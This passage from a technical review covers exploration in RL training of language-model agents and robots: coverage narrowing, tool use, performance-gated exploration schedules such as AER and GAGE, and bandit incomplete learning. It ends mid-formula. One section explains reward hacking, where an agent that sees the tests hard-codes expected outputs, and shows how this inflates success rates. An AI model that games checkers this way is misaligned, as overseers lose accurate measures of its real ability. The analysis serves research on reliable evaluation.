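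ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, argued the opposite. It claimed that narrowing appears only in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. Nvidia trained the model for an unusually long time and used several measures to sustain exploration, including a looser upper clipping limit and a KL penalty whose reference policy was periodically reset.

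Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a group that included four of ProRL's developers, retested ProRL question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the base model and the trained model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question and recorded which models solved it at least once. The table shows the number of questions with each outcome for the second version of ProRL.

| Solved by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
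|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Trained model only | 9 | 39 |
| Base model only | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

Most of the 48 newly solved questions lie outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers would expect, but the model lost more questions than it gained there too. Often the main change was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the success rate from 12% to 96%, yet both it and the original model solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with the original model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original model scored 40%.

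A model's success rate on its training problems can keep rising when its performance on other problems has barely improved or has got worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). After the fifth epoch, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while the rate on a separate test stayed at about 72%. On two harder tests, the average success rate rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, and pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

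During this run, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Total coverage can therefore fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model could already solve. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

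Counts of gained and lost problems need careful interpretation, because a model that rarely solves a problem may solve it in one test and not in the next. Chen and colleagues calculate how often this would happen if the model had not changed. If a model fails 256 attempts and then succeeds once in the next 256, that is weak evidence of a gain, because an unchanged model's single success would fall in the second set half the time. Five successes are stronger evidence, because all five would fall in the second set only about 3% of the time.

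*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that early training may narrow coverage and prolonged training can widen it. The closely tracked runs do not fit this well. Chen and colleagues found that new successes peaked early while losses accumulated. Wu and colleagues tracked a different 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. Its coverage grew partway through on two of six tests but ended below the starting level on both. These runs may have been too short for the later widening to begin.

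*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that trained models outperformed their base models at every number of attempts tested. It drew 128 responses per problem, which may be too few to detect a reversal that appears only after several hundred. So far, the evidence for narrowing is strongest for mathematics at large numbers of attempts, and the newly solved problems show that narrowing is not the only effect.

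### Agents that use tools

The dispute began with models that reason only in text, and giving them tools might change the answer. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) offers a proof that a code interpreter strictly enlarges the set of solutions a model can produce. In practice, however, a solution must also be likely enough for the model to actually produce it. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small.

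In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 4 and 7 billion parameters to solve problems with a code interpreter. They measured exploitation by average accuracy over 32 attempts and exploration by pass@32. Under two of their three training methods, both measures rose by more than 10 percentage points on AIME. With the better of the two, the smaller agent's average accuracy rose from 33.2% to 70.9% on AIME 2024 and from 29.8% to 68.1% on AIME 2025.

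The third method, the baseline, showed the familiar trade-off between average accuracy and pass@32, and its average accuracy peaked at only 54.7% and 40.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a tight upper clipping limit and a strong KL penalty, which kept the agent too close to its old way of reasoning. Their results show that the success rate can rise without reducing coverage at 32 attempts, but coverage could still fall at the hundreds or thousands of attempts where other researchers found losses.

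*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second dimension, the number of rounds of tool use. Its measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds when each allows at most $T$ rounds. More rollouts can make up for bad luck, but they cannot replace a search that depends on the result of an earlier one. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is.

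Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions, giving it a search tool and a reward for exactly correct answers. They tested it on 100 comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and 100 bridge questions, where the second search depends on the first. As a control, they also tested it on 100 mathematics problems without the tool. The table shows results with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of search.

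| Questions | Success rate before | Success rate after | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.5% | 43.3% | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 18.6% | 27.8% | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 36.3% | 33.5% | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the bridge questions, coverage grew while the success rate fell slightly, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. A performance gate would have shown no progress. On the five newly solved questions, the untrained agent had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for the second search, whereas the trained agent usually copied the linking name into its next query.

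The evidence for wider coverage is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also tested only one model and one small training set.

They trained another agent with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other rollout in the batch retrieved. It solved 78 bridge questions, with four gained and three lost. But a memory conflict on a shared computer had stopped this run at step 700 of 1,000, and the agent without the bonus had also solved 78 at step 850. The comparison therefore does not show whether the bonus helped or harmed.

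Supervised training on the same 200 questions reduced the number of solved bridge questions to 73. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where supervised training preserved or extended coverage on all six tests and reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The difference may be due to the demonstrations, which Zhai and colleagues built from a fixed template. The average number of distinct search sequences per question fell from 40 to 15.

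The limit on the number of turns can change which agent looks better. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on four tasks with different turn limits. The table gives pass@8 for a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO.

| Task | Before, quarter of the turns | After, quarter of the turns | Before, all turns | After, all turns |
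|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling software functions | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With all the turns available, the trained agent won on every task. With a quarter of them, it won on none.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues placed both agents in the same intermediate situations and scored their next actions. The trained agent did better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors. In the programming run, the reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331 while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097.

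This matters most when an agent cannot undo its actions, such as changes to a live database. The weakness can be avoided, at least in these tests. When Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the turn limit during training, the agent beat the untrained model on all four tasks, even with a quarter of the turns.

A short-term average can mislead because it covers few rollouts. In Zhai and colleagues' run, each training batch held eight rollouts on each of two questions. The success rate of individual batches ranged from 0% to 94%, while the long-run average was 33% to 50%. A rule that ended a bonus once a single batch reached 60% could have ended it by chance.

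Averages over many rollouts can also hide problems that affect only some of them. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training runs in which average reward, loss and entropy stayed steady while the largest updates grew. The growth appeared in text the agent wrote after tool calls, where its probabilities moved further and further from the reference policy's. Microsoft reproduced the pattern only in small experiments but suggests tracking the text before and after tool calls separately.

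### How exploration lowers the measured rate

Suppose that an agent's best current behaviour succeeds 60% of the time. The agent deviates from it at random in 30% of rollouts, and only 10% of those succeed. The measured success rate is

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

If the designers switch off the deviations, the rate jumps to 60%, although the agent has learned nothing.

A schedule that reduces exploration as the success rate rises can therefore respond to a rise that it caused. In the example, cutting the share of deviating rollouts from 30% to 20% raises the success rate from 45% to 50%. If the schedule responds by cutting the share to 10%, the rate rises to 55%, which appears to justify another cut.

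Testing without deviations avoids this problem but can miss real learning. If the agent gets better at the alternative behaviour, so that 40% of deviating rollouts succeed instead of 10%, the success rate during training rises from 45% to 54%. A test without deviations gives 60% before and after, so it misses the improvement, even if the alternative would eventually have overtaken the current best behaviour.

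Small amounts of randomness at each step add up over a long rollout. An agent that deviates in 3.5% of its decisions will deviate at least once in 30% of rollouts with ten decisions. For language models, designers usually control this randomness through the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Training usually concentrates the policy on fewer tokens, so the same temperature produces less randomness after training than before.

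Lower randomness could therefore explain part of a higher success rate and part of a lower pass@k. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge not testing other temperatures. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explained only part of the gap.

Matching entropy is an imperfect correction. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's final answers became more predictable (their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66) even though its wording became less predictable (average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52).

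### Successes that the checker should not have accepted

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in mathematics by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Most of these problems had been solved by sound reasoning at least once, but some only by luck. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

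With thousands of attempts, a model is more likely to reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 99.97% chance of finding the right answer to a given problem within 8,192 attempts. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and the first version of ProRL solved 25. Language models do not guess evenly, but a base model with more varied answers has more chances to be right by accident. The base model may never have had a sound solution to some of the problems that the model appeared to lose the ability to solve during training.

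Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect results at this scale. Programming tasks provide a partial check because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal between base and trained models on programming tasks.

A checker can also reject correct work, and training then raises the success rate by teaching the agent to give answers in a form the checker accepts. Mathematics models usually have to put their final answer in a box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test. They conclude that part of the early gain from reinforcement learning comes from learning to follow instructions and present answers properly. These skills are useful, but a performance gate would count the gain as progress in mathematics.

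An agent that writes code has more ways to satisfy a checker without doing the task. If it can see the tests, it could write a program that returns the expected outputs for those inputs and fails on all others. Suppose such an exploit appears in one rollout in 10,000. A run of 300 steps with 2,048 rollouts per step would produce it about 61 times, even if training did not make it more common. On a task that the agent cannot otherwise solve, a rollout that uses the exploit may be the only one in its group to pass, and GRPO would then reinforce it strongly.

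More exploration makes finding the exploit more likely. If it makes unusual behaviour ten times as common, the exploit will first appear after about 1,000 rollouts on average instead of 10,000. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour rewards an exploit just as it rewards a legitimate new method.

The exploit can then raise the success rate enough to end exploration. Suppose that an agent solves 45 of 100 tasks correctly and learns to exploit the checker on another 20. Its measured success rate is 65%, which passes a gate set at 60%, so the agent loses its exploration bonus before it has found real solutions to those 20 tasks. Pass@k would not reveal the problem, because it relies on the same checker. Designers would have to read a sample of the accepted rollouts, as Yue and colleagues did, or run the agent's programs on held-out tests.

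## Schedules that reduce exploration as performance rises

Before tying exploration to results, designers can tie it to the step count, as SPEAR does for its tool-call reward. At step $t$ of training, the weight of that reward is

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right) \text{ for } t \leq T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ afterwards}$$

where $T$ is the length of the decay. With $T = 200$, the weight is 0.85 at step 50, 0.5 at step 100 and 0.15 at step 150. A straight line would give 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the cosine keeps the bonus stronger in the first half of the decay and weaker in the second. By step 150, one more call adds only as much to the average reward as 0.7 percentage points of success rate, down from 5 at full weight.

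In the mathematics runs, the weight of self-imitation rises along a similar curve over 300 steps. It reaches 0.25 at step 100 and 0.75 at step 200, when the tool-call reward ends.

### Choosing the length and shape of a clock schedule

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* uses a decay of 200 steps for all five of its task types and recommends 100 to 200 steps in general. Tools that are hard to master, such as those with many fields to fill in, need a longer decay, and designers can start with one that lasts the full run. But Qin and colleagues also discourage long decays, because the bonus then interferes with the outcome reward for longer.

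The right decay length depends on how fast the agent will learn, which designers can only guess before the run. With a 200-step decay, an agent that masters its tool by step 50 still receives 85% of the bonus, which distracts it.

Qin and colleagues favor a smooth transition from exploration to exploitation because they see no clear line between the two during training. Evidence from other language models is less clear about what shape the schedule should have. *CDE* (2025) tested four schedules for a bonus that rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability. All three schedules that reduced the bonus beat a constant one, and the best was a staircase, which keeps the bonus strong early on and then cuts it abruptly. The cosine and linear schedules apparently weakened the bonus too soon.

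*ICPO* (2025) ran a similar comparison for a bonus based on the model's confidence in its own responses. Again, reducing the bonus worked better than keeping it constant, but the best schedule raised the weight gradually before lowering it. Starting at full weight caused too much early exploration. The two bonuses reward different things, so both results can be right, but designers can learn little from them about which schedule to use for a third kind of bonus.

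### Signals that could replace the clock

In an appendix on future work, Qin and colleagues discuss three signals that could guide a schedule instead of the step count. Policy entropy, one of the three, is easy to monitor and allows frequent adjustments, but its relation to the right amount of exploration differs from task to task, and a few unusual tokens can distort it. Their measurements also suggest that an agent's interaction with its environment can increase without a matching change in entropy.

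A schedule could also depend on the agent's curiosity or confidence, so that the agent explores more when it is unsure what to do or what will happen next. This often requires training an extra model to predict the environment and comparing its predictions with what happens.

The remaining option is to base the schedule on performance, such as the task completion rate or the number of tool calls. Qin and colleagues warn that these metrics may be deceptive, but only in a remark about future work. They did not build a schedule that follows either metric, so their paper cannot show how often or how badly such a schedule would fail. The experiments on performance gates come from other research, mostly on robot control.

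### Simple performance gates

One of the simplest schedules controls $\epsilon$, the share of random actions in $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. The usual practice is to shrink $\epsilon$ by a fixed proportion after every rollout. In *RBED*, Maroti (2019) proposed shrinking it only when a rollout's reward reaches a threshold, then raising the threshold.

The example is CartPole, a standard test in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score at most 200. At first, the score threshold is 0 and $\epsilon$, the probability of a random action, is 1. Each time a rollout meets the threshold, $\epsilon$ falls by 1/195 and the threshold rises by one point, so the agent stops acting at random only after meeting 195 successive targets. Over 20 runs, agents trained this way solved the task more reliably than those with the usual decay, although the usual decay was faster when it worked.

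Since this rule depends only on the latest rollout, an agent can satisfy it by luck. An agent that scores 100 or more in one rollout out of twenty will pass a threshold of 100 after about twenty attempts without having improved, and $\epsilon$ never goes back up. Maroti also acknowledges that the method is hard to use when rewards do not indicate how well the agent is performing.

Other rules reduce random actions when the agent's value estimates (its predictions of future reward) stop changing. Stable estimates can mean that the agent has little left to learn, but the estimate for an action also stops changing when the agent no longer tries it.

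### A gate for each question

A gate based on an overall success rate can remove exploration from hard tasks because the agent has mastered easy ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* by giving each question its own gate. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on easy and hard mathematics problems separately, with entropy bonuses of different strengths. A stronger bonus improved accuracy on the hard problems and reduced it on the easy ones. A very strong bonus, with a coefficient of 0.1, made accuracy drop suddenly on both.

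Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), therefore gives question $q$ an entropy bonus with the coefficient

$$\lambda(q) = \alpha \, \frac{\max(0,\ \rho - a(q))}{\rho}$$

where $a(q)$ is the share of correct answers among the current rollouts on that question and $\rho$ is the accuracy at which the bonus ends. If $\rho$ is 50%, a question with no correct answers gets the full coefficient $\alpha$, one with 25% correct answers gets half of it, and one with 50% or more gets nothing.

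A second rule adjusts $\alpha$ for all questions together. It raises $\alpha$ when the policy's entropy is below a set fraction of its initial value and lowers $\alpha$ when the entropy is above that level. The table gives average scores on four sets of competition and school mathematics problems, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Clip-Cov, the strongest alternative tested, slows the loss of entropy by restricting updates to certain tokens, and it has no performance gate.

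| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 61.5% | 33.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| GRPO with AER | 51.1% | 72.5% | 55.4% | 76.0% |

AER improved both the success rate and coverage at 32 attempts by 7 to 10 percentage points over plain GRPO. But Clip-Cov came within 2 points of AER on every measure. Most of the improvement may therefore come from preserving entropy, which any effective method could do, and the gate may add little.

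A gate for each question is also based on less data. If the agent solves a question 30% of the time and attempts it eight times, it will get at least four answers right in about 19% of cases and lose the bonus for that update. The loss is temporary, because the method recalculates the coefficient the next time the question comes up. A more lasting problem arises if the agent can solve a question 60% of the time in text alone but could solve it 90% of the time with a tool. With $\rho$ at 50%, this question would usually get no bonus.

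### Minimum randomness for a robot

*Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a performance gate on simulated robots and deliberately gave it wrong targets. In the main experiments, the policy draws each joint's command from a normal distribution. A neural network sets the mean, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how much the commands vary. Ordinary PPO training quickly reduces $\sigma$, often before the robot has found a good way to move.

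Their method, GAGE, prevents $\sigma$ from falling below

$$\sigma_{\min} = \sigma_0 (1 - g)$$

where $g$ is the agent's performance divided by a target and $\sigma_0$ is the minimum when performance is zero. Commands range from −1 to 1. With $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, the minimum spread is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 when the agent is halfway to its target, and 0 when it gets there. A moving average over rollouts keeps a single lucky one from having much effect.

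GAGE adds nothing to the reward, so the agent gets no extra reward for acting at random. Yan and colleagues also switched off the usual entropy bonus. The formula sets only a lower limit on the policy's randomness, which can stay higher if training favours it.

For discrete actions, they divided each joint's range into 11 settings. The network gives each setting a score, called a logit, and the probability of a setting is proportional to the exponential of its logit. GAGE limits the gap between the highest and lowest logits to

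$$D = D_0 + (D_1 - D_0)\, g$$

so that each of the $K$ settings keeps a probability of at least

$$\frac{e^{-D}}{e^{-D} + K - 1}$$

For the ant robot described below, the best values were $D_0 = 4$ and $D_1 = 20$. With these values, the guaranteed minimum is 0.18% at the start, 0.003% when the agent is a quarter of the way to its target, and less than one in a million halfway there. With continuous actions, half of the minimum spread would still remain at the halfway point. The discrete version therefore allows exploration to fade much earlier, although both versions are linear in $g$.

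GAGE enforces the limit by dividing all the logits by the same number. Yan and colleagues prefer this to mixing in a uniform distribution, which adds the most probability to the least likely actions, often the ones that make a robot fall. In their example with four actions, mixing raises the probability of the least likely action from 0.1% to 14%, while dividing the logits raises it to 10% for the same entropy.

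These limits would not suit a language model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a maximum gap of 5, the most likely token could have a probability of only about 0.1%, even if all the others were at the minimum. The maximum gap would have to be at least 16.5 from the start for that token to reach 99%.

### Five difficult movements

Yan and colleagues designed five tasks in which a robot can easily settle for something less than the intended movement:

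| Task | Intended movement |
|---|---|
| Tightrope | A humanoid walks sideways along a bar 10 cm thick, at 2 m/s |
| Dribbling | A humanoid dribbles a football at 3.5 m/s and turns on command |
| Cartwheel | A humanoid turns cartwheels at 6 radians per second |
| Balance beam | A robot dog climbs a sloping beam 10 cm wide, at 2 m/s |
| Ant acrobatics | A four-legged robot balances a 2 m pole while rolling a ball under its feet |

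With $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, GAGE solved all five tasks, whereas PPO with its default settings failed. Choosing the best of eight entropy bonuses for each task helped PPO on all but the balance beam, but GAGE still did better. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, GAGE did worse because the robots' movements were too random.

RND, the novelty bonus that worked well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, slowed the decline of $\sigma$ but did not solve the tasks, and in some cases it made the robots perform worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because most new situations for a balancing robot are ways of falling over.

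GAGE was also less sensitive to the details of the reward. With a coefficient of 0.01 on the penalty for large joint commands, the tuned PPO agent earned about nine times as much at dribbling as it did with 0.04. GAGE remained reliable on every task with coefficients from 0.005 to 0.04, though it struggled on two of them at 0.08.

The benefit was smaller on HumanoidBench, a public set of humanoid tasks. Yan and colleagues added GAGE to a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and compared it with two tuned versions without the gate. Final performance was similar on most of the 12 tasks and better on three, which involved hurdles, a high bar and stairs. For walking and running, GAGE matched the stronger of the two versions with 40% of the training steps. So the gate seems to matter most when a task has inferior solutions that an agent can easily settle on.

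### Comparing the gate with a clock

Much of the benefit may come from controlling randomness directly, whether or not the control depends on performance. To test this, Yan and colleagues lowered $\sigma$ from 0.8 to 0 along fixed curves. Several of these schedules were competitive, and the cosine curve often matched GAGE on individual tasks. GAGE was best overall across the five tasks and did not require designers to pick a different curve for each one.

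Every clock schedule for the strength of the entropy bonus did worse than the best constant bonus, which seems to contradict the findings of *CDE* and *ICPO*. However, the comparison was uneven, because the researchers chose the constant coefficient separately for each task, whereas all the schedules started at 0.01 and fell to 0.00000001 on a logarithmic scale. On the tightrope, the best constant was 0.0052. A schedule that falls in a straight line on that scale drops below this value after only 5% of training, so the schedules may have done worse because they removed the bonus too soon.

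The best constant entropy bonus also beat population-based training, which adjusts the bonus according to results. This method ran eight agents at once, regularly replaced weak ones with copies of stronger ones, and varied the copies' bonuses. Yan and colleagues suggest that it did worse because frequent changes to the bonus keep changing the objective the agent is learning to maximize. Another possible reason is that the eight agents split the usual amount of practice, so each got only an eighth of it.

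### When the target is wrong

A performance gate needs a target for good performance, but for a new task nobody may know the best achievable return. Yan and colleagues tested how much an error in the target matters by training GAGE with targets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 5 and 10 times the return of the best tuned PPO agent.

In four of the five tasks, agents with the two lowest targets failed to learn anything meaningful. A target of ten times the reference also reduced performance, because exploration stayed too high for the policy to settle. Agents with targets in between did at least as well as tuned PPO. On the cartwheel, tightrope and balance beam, a wide range of targets improved performance further.

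The pattern follows from the formula for the minimum spread. The table shows the minimum for $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, assuming the reference return is the correct target.

| Share of reference return earned | Target 0.1× | Target 0.25× | Target 1× | Target 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.475 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |

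If the target is ten times too low, the minimum spread reaches zero when the agent has earned only 10% of the correct target, although it should still be 0.45 at that point. Since GAGE replaces the entropy bonus, nothing else then prevents ordinary training from narrowing the policy. If the target is ten times too high, an agent that matches the reference must still act with a spread of at least 0.45, which makes precise movement very difficult.

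When the right target is uncertain, it is safer to set it too high than too low. A target five times too high did no worse than tuned PPO, while one four times too low usually ruined the run. Yan and colleagues advise starting near a reasonable reference return, and raising the target to as much as twice that return only if training reliably reaches the reference and then levels off. On HumanoidBench they used 1.5 times the published target for each task.

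A reference return can come from an agent that converged prematurely. If that agent learned a poor way to move and got only a quarter of the achievable return, a target equal to its return is too low by a factor of four. Higher targets improved returns on three of the tasks, which suggests that the tuned PPO agents had fallen short of the achievable return there.

The same error can occur with a success rate. Take the agent that could solve 60% of its problems in text and another 25% with an interpreter. A target of 60% would remove all support for exploration once the agent had solved the text problems, while a target of 85% would leave 29% of that support.

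### Which rewards count as performance

GAGE can also go wrong if the performance figure includes the wrong rewards. Robot designers usually combine a goal reward, such as one for moving at the right speed, with auxiliary rewards for staying upright or saving energy. When the two are available separately, Yan and colleagues calculate $g$ from the goal reward alone. Auxiliary rewards may not match the task's purpose, and their maximum is often hard to determine, whereas the task description usually gives the maximum goal reward.

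In the tightrope task, the reward for speed has a weight of 0.5, while the rewards for staying on the bar and keeping the right orientation each have a weight of 1. Suppose that each reward can range from zero to its weight, and that standing still earns nothing for speed. A robot that stands still then gets 2 out of a possible 2.5 at each time step, or 80%, and also saves energy. If $g$ included all three rewards, the minimum spread would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 before the robot took a step. If $g$ includes only the goal reward, it is zero and the minimum stays at 0.5.

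With one of the two best entropy bonuses, three out of five runs of PPO with discrete actions produced a robot that stood still. These robots got deceptively high returns because they used little energy. With a stronger bonus, all five robots learned to move, but they were unsteady, wasted energy and got lower returns. Yan and colleagues chose PPO's settings by average return, so their search picked the weaker bonus.

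Under the full reward, GAGE agents that walked earned more than agents that stood still. Yan and colleagues therefore treat standing still as premature convergence rather than reward hacking, in which an agent maximises a flawed reward. The total reward could thus be an adequate objective, even though a halfway value was a poor sign of progress.

The total reward may still be usable when nothing else is available. In the experiments with wrong targets, $g$ came from the total return, including auxiliary rewards, and GAGE still matched or beat tuned PPO when the target was reasonable. Separating the rewards removes one source of error, but the target still needs to be sensible.

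### Randomness in the wrong joints

A schedule based on entropy instead of performance has a similar weakness. On the tightrope and in ant acrobatics, the average $\sigma$ of tuned PPO agents fell at first, then rose steadily while their performance stayed flat. Yan and colleagues think the agents were collecting the entropy bonus by moving at random in joints that did not affect their current behaviour, so the rise in $\sigma$ could be mistaken for renewed exploration.

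The entropy of a normal distribution is $\log \sigma$ plus a constant, and the entropies of independent joints add up. If a robot doubles $\sigma$ in seven irrelevant joints and halves it in seven important ones, its total entropy does not change. A designer who watched only the total would miss the drop in exploration in the important joints.

GAGE prevents this exchange by applying the same minimum to every joint, but a joint that needs precision must then stay as random as one that does not. Yan and colleagues suggest separate minimums as future work. They also expect the method to be less useful when rewards are rare and come only after many steps, since random movement may never reach one. Language-model agents that receive a reward only for a correct final answer often face this problem.

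### How the schedule can drive its own metric

A schedule that reduces exploration as performance rises also affects the metric it follows. Taking fewer random actions usually raises the success rate even if the agent has learned nothing new, and the higher rate then triggers another cut in exploration.

The target success rate determines whether this feedback loop dies down or ends exploration. In the earlier example, the agent's best behaviour succeeds 60% of the time and its deviating rollouts succeed 10% of the time. A schedule like GAGE's sets the share of deviating rollouts to $60\% \times (1 - g)$, where $g$ is the measured success rate divided by the target. The agent learns nothing at any stage in the table.

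| Adjustment | Deviating, target 100% | Measured success | Deviating, target 50% | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| First | 42% | 39% | 24% | 48% |
| Second | 37% | 42% | 2% | 59% |
| Third | 35% | 43% | 0% | 60% |
| Final | 34% | 43% | 0% | 60% |

With a target of 100%, the loop reduces exploration by almost half and then holds it steady. With a target of 50%, the loop ends exploration after three adjustments, and the success rate doubles. In this example, exploration continues only if the target is higher than 60%, the rate the agent would achieve with no deviations. A target of 50% is therefore too low, but it looks ambitious because the measured rate is only 30% at the starting level of exploration.

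The loop may be one reason low targets did so much damage in the robot experiments. A balancing robot that moves less randomly falls less often, so its return rises, which lowers the minimum spread further. Yan and colleagues did not measure this effect separately from the direct effect of a low target.

The loop can also keep exploration too high. If random movements keep knocking a robot off the beam, its return stays low, so the minimum spread stays high and the robot keeps falling. This would fit the poor results with $\sigma_0 = 1$ and with a target of ten times the reference return.

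A clock schedule has no such loop, because the agent's results do not change the step count. Some performance gates can reverse, which is a partial safeguard. GAGE's minimum spread rises again if performance falls, and AER restores the bonus for a question that the agent starts to get wrong, whereas Maroti's rule never restores random actions. But these gates reverse only when the metric drops, and ending exploration too soon usually raises the success rate at first, so the gate does not restore exploration.

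## What happens when exploration ends too soon

Ending exploration too soon matters mainly because later training often can't correct the mistake. An agent that stops trying an option gets no more evidence about it and no more practice at it. Bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards, isolate the loss of evidence because practice doesn't improve any of the options.

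### Settling on the worse option

The simplest strategy, explore-then-commit, is to try each of two options $n$ times and then stay with the one that has the higher average. Suppose that rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that the better option's true average is higher by $\Delta$. Each observed average has a variance of $1/n$, so their difference has a variance of $2/n$, and the chance of committing to the worse option is

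$$\Phi\left(-\Delta\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses a gap of 0.2. The loss is the expected shortfall over 10,000 choices, compared with always choosing the better option.

| Trials of each option | Chance of committing to the worse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 655 |
| 100 | 8% | 174 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 84 |

If the agent tries each option 400 times, almost all of its loss comes from exploring. If it tries each option 10 times, it loses only 2 by exploring, but it then has a one-in-three chance of losing about 2,000.

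An agent that keeps updating its averages after the trial period can correct some mistakes but not all. For example, suppose an agent has two options that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, tries each once, and from then on picks the one with the higher average. There is a 20% chance that the better option fails on its only trial while the worse one succeeds. The agent then never tries the better option again, because that option's average stays at zero while the other's, which includes one success, always stays above zero.

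Language models can also stop exploring too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two other models, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. The model saw the full record before each of its 50 choices. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to pick the better helper either nearly every time in a run or almost never. With a gap this small, even an agent that split its 50 choices equally would favour the worse helper about 24% of the time. The models' wrong choices are therefore weaker evidence of poor exploration than how rarely they checked those choices.

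An agent can plan optimally and still settle permanently on the worse option. The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that this can happen to a shop choosing between two prices without knowing how customers will respond. Economists call this incomplete learning. It happens because an agent that discounts the future will give up only a limited amount of immediate reward for information.

Suppose a familiar option succeeds 50% of the time, and a new one succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan is to try the new option until its failures outnumber its successes by three, then abandon it. If the new option is the 60% one, the agent will still abandon it with probability $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 30%. The agent then has no reason to reconsider, because the familiar option provides no information about the new one.

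### Why a rare action stays rare

A policy-gradient agent doesn't explicitly commit to one action, but training can reinforce an action only when the policy samples it. If an action has a probability of 0.001 per rollout, a group of 16 rollouts contains it with probability $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%, so the agent would need about 63 groups on average to sample it once.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe how an action gets that rare even if it is correct. GRPO gives all correct rollouts in a group the same advantage, so a solution that appears more often receives more of the total push. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the expected change in their relative probability at each update is

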